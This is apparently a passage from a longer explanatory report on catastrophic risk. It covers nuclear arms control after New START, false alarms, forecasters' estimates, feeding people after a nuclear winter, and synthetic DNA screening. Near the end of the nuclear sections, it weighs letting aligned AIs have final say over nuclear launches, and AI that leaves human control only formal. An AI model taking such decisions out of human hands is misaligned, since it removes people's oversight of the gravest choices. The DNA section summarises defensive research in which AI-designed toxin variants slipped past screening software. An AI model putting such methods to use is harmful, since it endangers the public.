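The number of warheads is a better guide to how bad a nuclear war could be than to how likely one is. Two countries with 500 warheads each could still blunder into using them.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has nearly stopped falling. It fell by 144 in the latest yearly count, while the number available for use rose by 141 to 9,745, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The total is falling only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling weapons they retired years ago. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expects that new warheads will soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled.

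### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers each, with on-site inspections to check compliance. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for another year. Donald Trump did not reply, and some American politicians argued that an extension would have made it harder to respond to China's build-up.

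It is unclear what has replaced the treaty. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have expired in August. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries have no formal limits, no tacit understandings and no talks on new ones. Some Cold War agreements remain in force, including one from 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war, but they deal with accidents and misunderstandings and do not limit weapons.

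Russia and the United States could each deploy more warheads quickly without building new ones. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Russia could put more warheads on each missile, and that the United States could do the same and also reactivate empty launchers. The federation counts about 1,930 American warheads and about 810 long-range Russian warheads in reserve.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reagan and Gorbachev used the same words in 1985. So did the five long-established nuclear powers in the White House's *P5 Statement on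 Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

The underlying disagreement is over how many warheads each country may keep. Trump wants a cap covering the United States, Russia and China, and said after private talks with Xi that he had received a positive response, according to Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). But China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Beijing insists on large American and Russian cuts before it accepts any limit. A cap at present levels would preserve an eightfold gap. An equal cap of 1,000 would require the United States and Russia to give up about four-fifths of their weapons and would allow China to add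 380. Russia also wants Britain and France counted, and France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

### How a war could start by mistake

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch almost at once, but ground radars can't confirm it until the missile rises above the horizon. Once officers have assessed the alarm and reached the president, he may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch. A country with a policy of launch on warning would fire before any warhead landed, to avoid losing its missiles on the ground.

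On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov later said he had never been certain. His job was to report, and others would have decided whether to launch, so nobody can say how close this came to war. But it happened at a very tense time, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner.

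On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and officers brought Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. After several minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Analysts disagree about how serious the danger was, because relations with the West were good.

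Relations between nuclear powers affect how officers interpret an alarm. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real surprise attack in a calm year is one in 1,000. An alarm is then about 100 times as likely to be false as real. Now suppose that, during a crisis, officers think there is a one-in-twenty chance of an attack that week. If the alarm sounds that week, they would judge it about 96% likely to be real, although the equipment is no better. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous during a crisis, when leaders are least able to dismiss it.

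### Measures against a mistaken launch

About 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are on high alert, ready for use at short notice. **De-alerting** would make them slower to fire, for instance by storing them away from their missiles. India and Pakistan are thought to store nearly all of their warheads this way, and China most of its own. The main objection is that countries would rush to put warheads back on missiles during a crisis, and each might fear that the other would finish first. Slow steps that both sides can monitor reduce that danger, but submarines are hard to monitor.

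**Ending launch on warning** requires less of both sides, because the missiles could stay ready. A president would plan to wait for proof of an attack, such as a nuclear explosion, before launching. The drawback is that a real attack could destroy most land-based missiles. This is a modest loss for the United States, since more than half of its deployed long-range warheads are on submarines, which an attacker can't reliably find. Russia depends more on land-based missiles and would give up more. Congress has also been an obstacle, repeatedly forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on lowering the alert level of American land-based missiles.

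**Crisis hotlines** date from 1963, after messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. They only help if both sides use them, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Designers of newer systems want one encrypted network that would survive an attack and connect the leaders of all nine nuclear states, together or in pairs. At Shenzhen, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers present.

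In a **failsafe review**, a government searches its own warning and command systems for ways a technical fault, false alarm or human error could lead to a launch. The United States announced one in 2022. A government can do a review alone and in secret, which makes it easy to start but also easy to do badly.

**Sharing early-warning data** would address the failures of 1983 and 1995 most directly. An officer who sees five missiles on his screen could ask whether the other side's equipment also shows a launch, or whether a neighbour has announced one. Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, in case the date change caused computer faults. Later that year Bill Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow. It never opened, first because of disputes over issues like taxes and legal liability, and then because relations worsened.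 An enemy might feed false data into such a system, so it could supplement a country's own sensors but not replace them.

The newest measure is human control of launch decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is one sentence long, nobody can verify compliance, and SIPRI notes growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into nuclear command and communications. The agreement also leaves room for AI to sort the satellite data, rate the threat and list the options, so that a person with five minutes to decide would be in charge only formally. No warning system has learned from data on a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one, so an AI system's confidence would rest on simulations. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile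 warning to be false, had his own reasons to doubt the system. Keeping people in charge protects best when they also have independent evidence and time to use it.

### What forecasters expect from these measures

The largest attempt to estimate the risk of nuclear war is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk. The survey covered 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters between March and August 2024. It defined a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. A sample of 401 members of the American public gave 10%.

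They then asked how far six policies would lower that risk, and how likely governments were to adopt each one in the next few years.

| Policy | Experts: fall in risk | Superforecasters: fall in risk | Experts: chance of adoption | Superforecasters: chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network for all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews by all nuclear states | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
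| Limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Test ban ratified by all nuclear states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End to making material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| US president loses sole power to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The study's best-known result, a halving of the risk, assumes that governments adopt every policy. Weighting each policy by its chance of adoption gives an expected reduction of about 13% using the experts' figures and 3% using the superforecasters'. If $500 million were spent campaigning for each policy, the expected reductions would be about 22% and 5%. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of different questions and ignore any overlap between policies.

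The package also leaves out de-alerting and launch on warning. There are few answers on launch on warning because only participants who chose to answer on Russia and NATO could be asked about it, and each of them saw three of that group's eight policies. A new treaty between Russia and the United States did fairly well in the same group. The median of 25 experts thought it would cut the risk by 20% and gave it a 20% chance of happening. The median participant expected summits between adversaries to have no effect on the risk, which is a reason not to expect much from Shenzhen unless the promised dialogue produces something.

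Participants disagreed about how much of the danger comes from mistakes. The median expert put the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack by 2030 at 1%, and of one launched in the false belief of being under attack at 1.3%. Superforecasters thought a deliberate attack was five times as likely as a mistaken one. In an earlier exercise, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters in 2022 considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely route to escalation. If the superforecasters are right, war itself is a larger part of the problem than the mistakes that better warning systems and reviews could prevent. Experts gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would more than double the risk of catastrophe. They thought fighting between Russia and the United States would triple it.

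### How far to trust the forecasts

Nuclear history can't show which group is closer. The experts' 5% works out at about 0.25% a year, and the superforecasters' 1% at about 0.05%. If the experts' rate had applied since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear catastrophe would have been 82%. At the superforecasters' rate it would have been 96%, and even at 1% a year it would have been 44%. Eighty-one years without a catastrophe make very high yearly risks unlikely, but they are consistent with all three rates.

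The experts also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%. Williams and colleagues scored participants on how well they predicted the typical expert's answers, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament scored people on predicting other people's answers. Experts who were worst at predicting the group's estimate of catastrophe gave a median risk of 25%, compared with 2% among the best. But experts who were good at predicting the group's answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe. Better scores went with lower estimates on the first test and higher estimates on the second, so neither test helps much in choosing whom to believe.

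The study also has more ordinary weaknesses. Few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and most experts worked in universities and think tanks instead of governments or armed forces. More experienced experts expected the policies to help less. A third of the participants gave at least one set of contradictory answers, which the researchers discarded. The researchers admit that their list of policies leans towards restraint and leaves out most ideas from people who think stronger arsenals deter war. Most evidence that good forecasters stay accurate comes from questions that resolve within six months.

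The ranking of the policies deserves more trust than the percentages. Both groups put the crisis network first and failsafe reviews second, and almost nobody in either group thought these policies would do harm. That is enough to justify adopting them, because they cost little, but not enough for a calculation that trades a given number of percentage points of nuclear risk against the risk from AI.

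### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

Ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of humanity. Extinction is very different, and there are few ways a nuclear war might cause it.

Blast and fire could kill an enormous number of people, but not everyone. If each of the 9,745 usable warheads killed 140,000 people, a high estimate for the Hiroshima bomb, the total would be about 1.4 billion, or a sixth of the world's population. Modern warheads are much more powerful, which would raise the total, but many would hit missile silos or targets already destroyed, which would lower it. Large parts of Africa, South America and Oceania contain few likely targets.

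Radioactive fallout reaches further, but it weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, radiation falls to a tenth of its level with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about 1% of its level after one hour, and after two weeks about 0.1%. Most people who were far from the explosions, or could stay under cover for a few weeks, would survive it.

Smoke from burning cities could reduce harvests across the world and starve far more people than the bombs killed. This is the only known effect of nuclear war with global reach, and billions of people survive even in the most severe published projections.

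This supports Ord's statement that no known pathway leads from present arsenals to extinction, but the words "known" and "present" both matter. Scientists first published the idea of nuclear winter in 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima, so they could have missed other effects. Arsenals can also grow now that no treaty limits the two largest. And a war could leave the survivors poorer, more violent and less able to cope with an engineered pandemic or a badly built AI, which could then cause extinction. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of that.

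The superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament imply that about one in 54 nuclear wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity would end the species, and the nuclear experts' estimates imply about one in 15. Even if policies halved the experts' 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, they would remove only about 0.0035 percentage points of background risk a year. Over a ten-year delay of superintelligence, that adds up to 0.035 points, far less than the one point of transition risk that McAleese hoped to remove with one year of safety research.

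If only extinction counts, reducing nuclear risk therefore barely changes how long humanity can safely wait for superintelligence. It matters far more to people who also want to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths. Nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors and superintelligence might not, so the risk of nuclear war is a poor reason to hurry towards superintelligence. This weakens the objection that no option is free of risk.

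### Whether AI would help with the politics

People who favour building advanced AI quickly can reply that all these measures depend on governments that have stopped reaching agreements. The joint warning centre has been pending since 2000, New START has lapsed, and Trump confirmed in November 2025 that he plans to resume nuclear tests, according to UNN's *Trump announced a possible nuclear disarmament plan*. They can argue that if politics has failed to reduce the risk, a superintelligence might succeed.

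Stalled arms control has recovered before. In late 1983, weeks after Petrov's alarm, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their missiles of that type. Gorbachev had come to power in between, and new technology did not cause the change.

AI could help with the technical side. Better analysis of satellite images would make cheating easier to detect, and better software might have recognised sunlight on clouds. But technical difficulty is rarely what stops these measures. Engineers have known how to build a hotline since the 1960s. However intelligent the adviser proposing a cap on warheads, China would still have a reason to refuse, because it has an eighth as many as its rivals. To remove such obstacles, a superintelligence would have to change what governments want, give one of them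 enough power to disarm the rest, or take the decision away from them. In the last stage of Plan A, governments give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear launches, the reverse of what Biden and Xi agreed. That might work after alignment is solved and every nuclear power trusts the result, but neither condition would be met in a race.

Before then, AI could easily make nuclear politics harder. Software that tracked submarines and mobile launchers would threaten the weapons that let a country wait before retaliating, which would strengthen the case for launch on warning. The median participant in the 2024 survey did not think more detectable submarines would change the risk, so this danger may be smaller than it looks. Hackers with AI tools could interfere with warning systems. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence might consider attacking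 while it still could.

A government can review its own systems, and a president can stop planning to launch on warning, without waiting for a rival to agree. Bush's 1991 announcement went further than either of these steps, and he made it before he knew how Moscow would respond.

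## Feeding people after a nuclear winter

Governments can also prepare for the famine that could follow a large nuclear war, including in countries that no missile hit. These preparations would help even if treaties and hotlines failed to prevent the war.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area. If there is enough to burn, they can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot high into the atmosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but black soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises into the stratosphere, where there is no rain. It can stay there for years and spread around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, the land cools, rainfall drops, and crops ripen late or die of frost.

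Parts of a nuclear winter have already happened. The volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, and its particles dimmed the sun. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* lists the growing-season frosts that came after, in June and August in the United States and July in China, and the famines that followed. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 put smoke into the stratosphere, where the sun lifted it higher and it lasted for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest war in the main famine estimates produces 250 times as much.

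Those estimates date from 2022, when a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers simulated six nuclear wars. The first five are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, weapons fall on the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three European countries.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
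| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, temperatures over cropland fall by almost 15°C, and the main crops produce about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. The United States, Russia and China each lose about 99% of their food. Smaller wars do most harm far from the fighting. In a war that produces 27 million tonnes of soot, crops and fish catches fall by 30% to 86% in the nuclear-armed countries further north, but by less than 10% in India and Pakistan, where it is warmer.

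The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, that people eat all their stored food in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people. It also assumes that farmers keep planting the same crops and nobody makes new kinds of food. The halt to trade explains all of the first row. In the same model, halting trade without any war would leave about 5% of the population, or some 350 million people, without enough food.

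### Doubts about the soot

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, examines each link in this chain and finds some of the largest uncertainties in the fires. Scientists don't know how well rubble burns, or how much of a modern city would burn, because materials and fire safety have changed since the last great city fires. They are also unsure how much soot the fires would make, how high it would rise and how much of it rain would remove on the way up. These uncertainties multiply, so if three such estimates were each too high by a factor of two, a predicted 150 million tonnes of soot would be about 19 million.

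The results also depend on which war is modelled. The National Academies suggest modelling a major war with 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the sixth row, with some aimed at targets outside cities. They also think a country is more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. However, once the smoke is thick enough, extra soot blocks little more light, so half the soot could still cause much more than half the cooling.

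Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that researchers largely agree on the effects of a great deal of soot reaching the stratosphere, but disagree on whether it would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross points out that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, which would be harder to defend if nuclear war caused severe cooling. That incentive is a reason to read their work carefully, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

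Preparation need not wait until the question about soot is settled, because a large volcanic eruption or asteroid impact would also block the sun. Such events are rare, however. ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people when farming fails, uses an estimate of about 0.01% a year for the chance of a supervolcanic eruption. If the doubters are right about soot, most of the case for preparing for a total harvest failure disappears, but there is still a case for preparing for smaller failures, such as several large farming regions losing their crops in the same year.

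### Stretching the food that exists

The most detailed model of a response is in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024). ALLFED funded the work and employs most of the team, so the team has an interest in the foods it studied. The researchers simulated the largest war in the table month by month for ten years. They estimated the share of the world's people who could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month if everyone else received nothing.

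The cheapest measures redirect food that already exists. In a normal year the world grows about 5,600 kcal per person per day. Roughly 2,000 of that goes to animals and 800 to fuel. Animals return about one calorie of eggs or milk for every six calories of feed, so governments would stop breeding grain-fed animals, except for milk, and send the grain to people. High prices would also cut waste from about a quarter of production to under a tenth.

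Rationing matters because the coldest years come later. In May, when the simulated war begins, the world's stores hold about 12 months of food. If people eat normally, they will run out just as harvests reach their worst.

### Growing and making new food

**Cool-tolerant crops** would move towards the equator, where the weather would become more like that of today's temperate countries. Farmers there would plant more potatoes, wheat, sugar beet and rapeseed. Potatoes would go from under 2% of the world's food cropland to 14%. This would take about ten months to raise output, and would lift the harvest in the coldest year from 11% to only 17% of normal. Winter wheat has an advantage because farmers sow it in autumn, so it can use the first light of spring.

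Greenhouses made of plastic sheeting would trap enough warmth to raise yields by about 44%. The plan is to build 190 million hectares of them, nearly the area of Mexico, starting after two months.

Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light, and farm construction could start within a month. The farmed area would have to expand by about 2,100 square kilometres a day. That would take some 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope daily, about 300 times what industry made in 2016. The world already makes enough of the raw plastic. Seaweed could supply at most a tenth of people's calories, because it is hard to digest and contains a lot of iodine.

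**Sugar from wood** would come from converted paper mills. Wood fibre is largely cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that enzymes can split. In the model, two-thirds of the world's mills are converted, starting after two months.

**Microbial protein** comes from bacteria that live on natural gas in large tanks. It is more nutritious than sugar but costs more and becomes available later. In the model, construction of these plants stops after 33 months because later ones would not run long enough to repay their cost.

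If food trade stopped and nobody adapted, the world could feed only 15% of its people. The table shows how the share rises as governments add measures.

| Measures in place | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste; crops for fuel go to people after 6 months, animal feed after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, and people always fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also all five new foods | 68% | 109% |

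The new foods add 17 percentage points without trade, but only 11 if nobody rations stored food. In Nigeria, which has little stored food and a late harvest, food runs short in the first six months, before most of the new supply arrives.

### One person's food in the first two years

A rough calculation for an average person shows how the measures combine. It assumes that the world shares its food evenly, that the first harvest after the war is 30% of normal (a guess), and that the second is 11%, the model's figure for the coldest year. The second-year figures for new foods are based on the model's results with trade and assume that seaweed reaches its limit. For the first year, the calculation assumes that production of each new food grows steadily once it starts.

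| Kcal per person per day | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest left for people if animals, fuel and waste take their usual share | 620 | 230 |
| Feed and fuel crops given to people | +620 | +230 |
| Less waste | +280 | +100 |
| Cool-tolerant crops | +60 | +350 |
| Seaweed | +100 | +210 |
| Greenhouses, sugar from wood and microbial protein | +120 | +280 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,400 |
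| Still missing from a need of 2,100 | 300 | 700 |

Stored food has to fill the gap. After some waste, it could supply about 1,930 kcal per person per day for one year, enough to fill the gap for both years and another 16 months. Without the new foods, the stores would run out before the end of the second year. If people changed nothing, they would eat well in the first year but have 230 kcal a day in the second.

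The calculation leaves out fish, meat and milk, as well as growth in new food production after the second year. When Rivers and colleagues include these, they find enough food for everyone throughout the ten years, provided that trade continues. They count only calories, and people living on these foods would also need extra sources of some vitamins, such as D and E.

### Trade and factories after a war

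The 109% figure depends on unrestricted trade, because the model treats the whole world as one country that shares everything. Governments have banned food exports over much smaller shocks, including the rice price rises of 2007–08, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Trade would shrink even without export bans. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models the war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot, and assumes that each country's exports fall in proportion to its lost harvest. Most countries lose at least half of their food imports, because the main exporters lie where the cooling is worst. The model may underestimate these losses, since a government with a third of its harvest gone might export nothing, but it also doesn't let countries find new suppliers. Australia and Argentina could still have grain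 to sell, and coastal countries would soon have more seaweed than their people could eat.

A more serious problem is that the factories might be destroyed. Paper mills and chemical plants are concentrated in the rich northern countries that would be targets in the largest war. Rivers and colleagues leave out destroyed power grids, lost trade in fertiliser and seeds, collapsed banks and continued fighting, and describe their results as a best case. The new foods would therefore be more dependable after a war between India and Pakistan, or a volcanic eruption, than after the larger war they were modelled for.

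*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that the United States, given some warning, could probably feed itself on factory-made food even if outdoor farming stopped. This finding assumes an intact industrial economy, so it is better evidence about a crop plague than about a war fought on American soil. Britain's experience in the Second World War is more encouraging. It switched farmland from livestock to staple crops and rationed food, and the diet of its poorest people improved, though it still had a working government and imports.

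### What preparation is worth

Rivers and colleagues expect the necessary research and pilot plants to cost between $30 million and $300 million, at most about four cents for each person alive. Suppose the chance of the largest war by 2045 is only one in 1,000, far below the forecasters' 1% to 5% for a nuclear catastrophe of any kind, and preparation has a one-in-ten chance of delivering the 17 percentage points that new foods add without trade, which would feed about 1.3 billion people. Preparation would then save about 130,000 lives in expectation, at $2,300 each if it costs $300 million. Jones valued a single year of an American's life at $250,000. By that standard, preparation would be worth the money even if those guesses were ten times too generous.

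Food preparation partly answers the no-zero-risk objection. It needs no advanced AI, and it complements efforts to prevent war. If the six policies in the forecasters' survey halved the chance of war and food preparation halved the deaths from famine, expected famine deaths would fall by three-quarters. But famine would probably leave survivors anyway, so these measures would reduce the risk of extinction only slightly. A superintelligence might do better by designing foods that grow faster or by preventing the war, though someone would still have to make equipment such as rope and keep the ports open.

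Preparation could also weaken deterrence. Some scientists argue that nuclear winter deters a first strike, because the attacker's own people would starve even if nobody fired back. A government confident that it could feed its people might fear starvation less. The effect is probably small, since retaliation is a far more immediate threat and no government could be confident in food production that nobody has tried at this scale.

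A single country could start on that last problem by paying a paper mill to switch to making sugar and timing how long the switch takes. To keep trade open, the main exporters need to agree before a failed harvest puts any of them under pressure from voters.

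## Screening synthetic DNA and forgoing mirror life

Food preparations limit deaths after a catastrophe has begun, but governments and companies can act earlier against an engineered pandemic by making the pathogen harder to obtain. One way is to check who orders synthetic DNA and what they order. Scientists can also agree never to build certain organisms, as many biologists now want to do for mirror-image bacteria.

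### What a DNA supplier checks

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence, the order of its chemical units (nucleotides), to a supplier that makes the DNA and ships it. Vaccine researchers rely on this service, but it could also supply part of a dangerous virus. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes a 2006 case in which a customer bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not vetted the purchase properly. Many researchers think the supplier is the best place to stop misuse, because the supplier turns a computer file into physical material.

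Jason Gammack, who heads a DNA company, describes the screening process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match doesn't prove bad intent, since vaccine developers order many of the same sequences. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent standards. Under all of them, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and check the legitimacy and purpose of anyone who orders a "sequence of concern", one that could help to build a dangerous agent.

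Most screening of synthetic DNA began voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a shared protocol, and the international standards body ISO published a screening standard in 2024. *Closing the implementation gap* notes that the nonprofit IBBIS gives away screening software, so cost is less of an excuse than it was. Yet *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen. Others may screen without advertising it, and the figure counts small and large firms equally. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used.

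Suppliers that skip the checks save money and can win orders that careful firms delay or refuse. Gammack therefore wants the government to regulate his own industry, and many competitors agree. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The costs look modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is.

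### Who has to screen

No major market yet requires every supplier to screen. The position in late 2026 is as follows.

| Place | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers that screen | Binding, in phases until October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
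| Britain | Guidance from 2024 for suppliers and customers | Voluntary |
| China | No national rule, though large suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke belong to the industry consortium | Voluntary |

The American policy dates from 5 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, sets out the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for new funding for up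 to five years.

Earlier American rules were weaker. The 2024 framework also tied screening to federal money, but *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that its first stage would have covered only sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. The framework also relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary practice to verified compliance real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

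The critics quoted there mostly support the policy and want it to go further. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that the rule doesn't cover orders under 50 nucleotides and that no single supplier sees what a customer buys elsewhere. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back. NIST also has to do a lot of work quickly without a guaranteed budget.

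The largest gap in screening is privately funded research. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and suppliers that serve only private customers are not required to screen them. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend the screening requirement to sales to private buyers, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills. A law would also be harder for a later president to undo.

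Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases. They think strict American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers. The effect would be much stronger under a law covering the whole market. Suppliers with no American customers would still have no reason to comply, and someone with bad intentions would look for one. British ministers are also considering a screening law, but The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* notes that a national rule would have limited effect unless other centres of DNA production adopt one too.

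### What gets past the checks

Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a made-up organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the order, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Although the test predates the new American policy, it is the best evidence that promises to screen are unreliable unless somebody checks the results. NIST will now send suppliers test orders to check their screening.

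Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to be screening by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). As a rough illustration, suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that these catch a dangerous order 90% of the time. A supplier picked at random would then stop the order 72% of the time. Someone who tried three suppliers would have a 63% chance of finding one that filled it, but there would be a 98% chance that at least one flagged it. Refusing an order therefore protects people much better if the supplier also tells the police, as the American policy requires.

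Sentinel Bio also wants to keep bad actors uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to combine with certification, because customers need to know which suppliers are certified and can then work out which are not. If every supplier had to screen, the problem would mostly disappear.

Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but AI tools can now design a protein that differs from a natural one and may still work in the same way. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used such tools to design variants of known dangerous proteins on a computer. They tested four commercial screening systems on more than 75,000 of these variants, according to heise online's *Study*.

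Thousands of the potential toxins passed the screening. The news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?* reported that one of the four systems missed more than 75% of them. The researchers worked with the software's suppliers to update it before publishing their results. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous variants, according to GlobalSpec. The improvement was large, but smaller than a jump from under 25% to 97%, because the first figure is for the worst system and all the variants, while the second is only for the variants most likely to work.

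The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. A redesigned toxin is also very different from a new pandemic virus, which needs many working parts. The repair went better than most in Anthropic's software project, where volunteers received far more reports than they could handle. Here a few companies maintained the software, and the researchers kept the weakness secret until an update was ready. But the update helps only suppliers that use the software, and it still depends on knowing what a threat looks like. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict which entirely new proteins could be dangerous.

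### How much AI adds to the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems (*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025).

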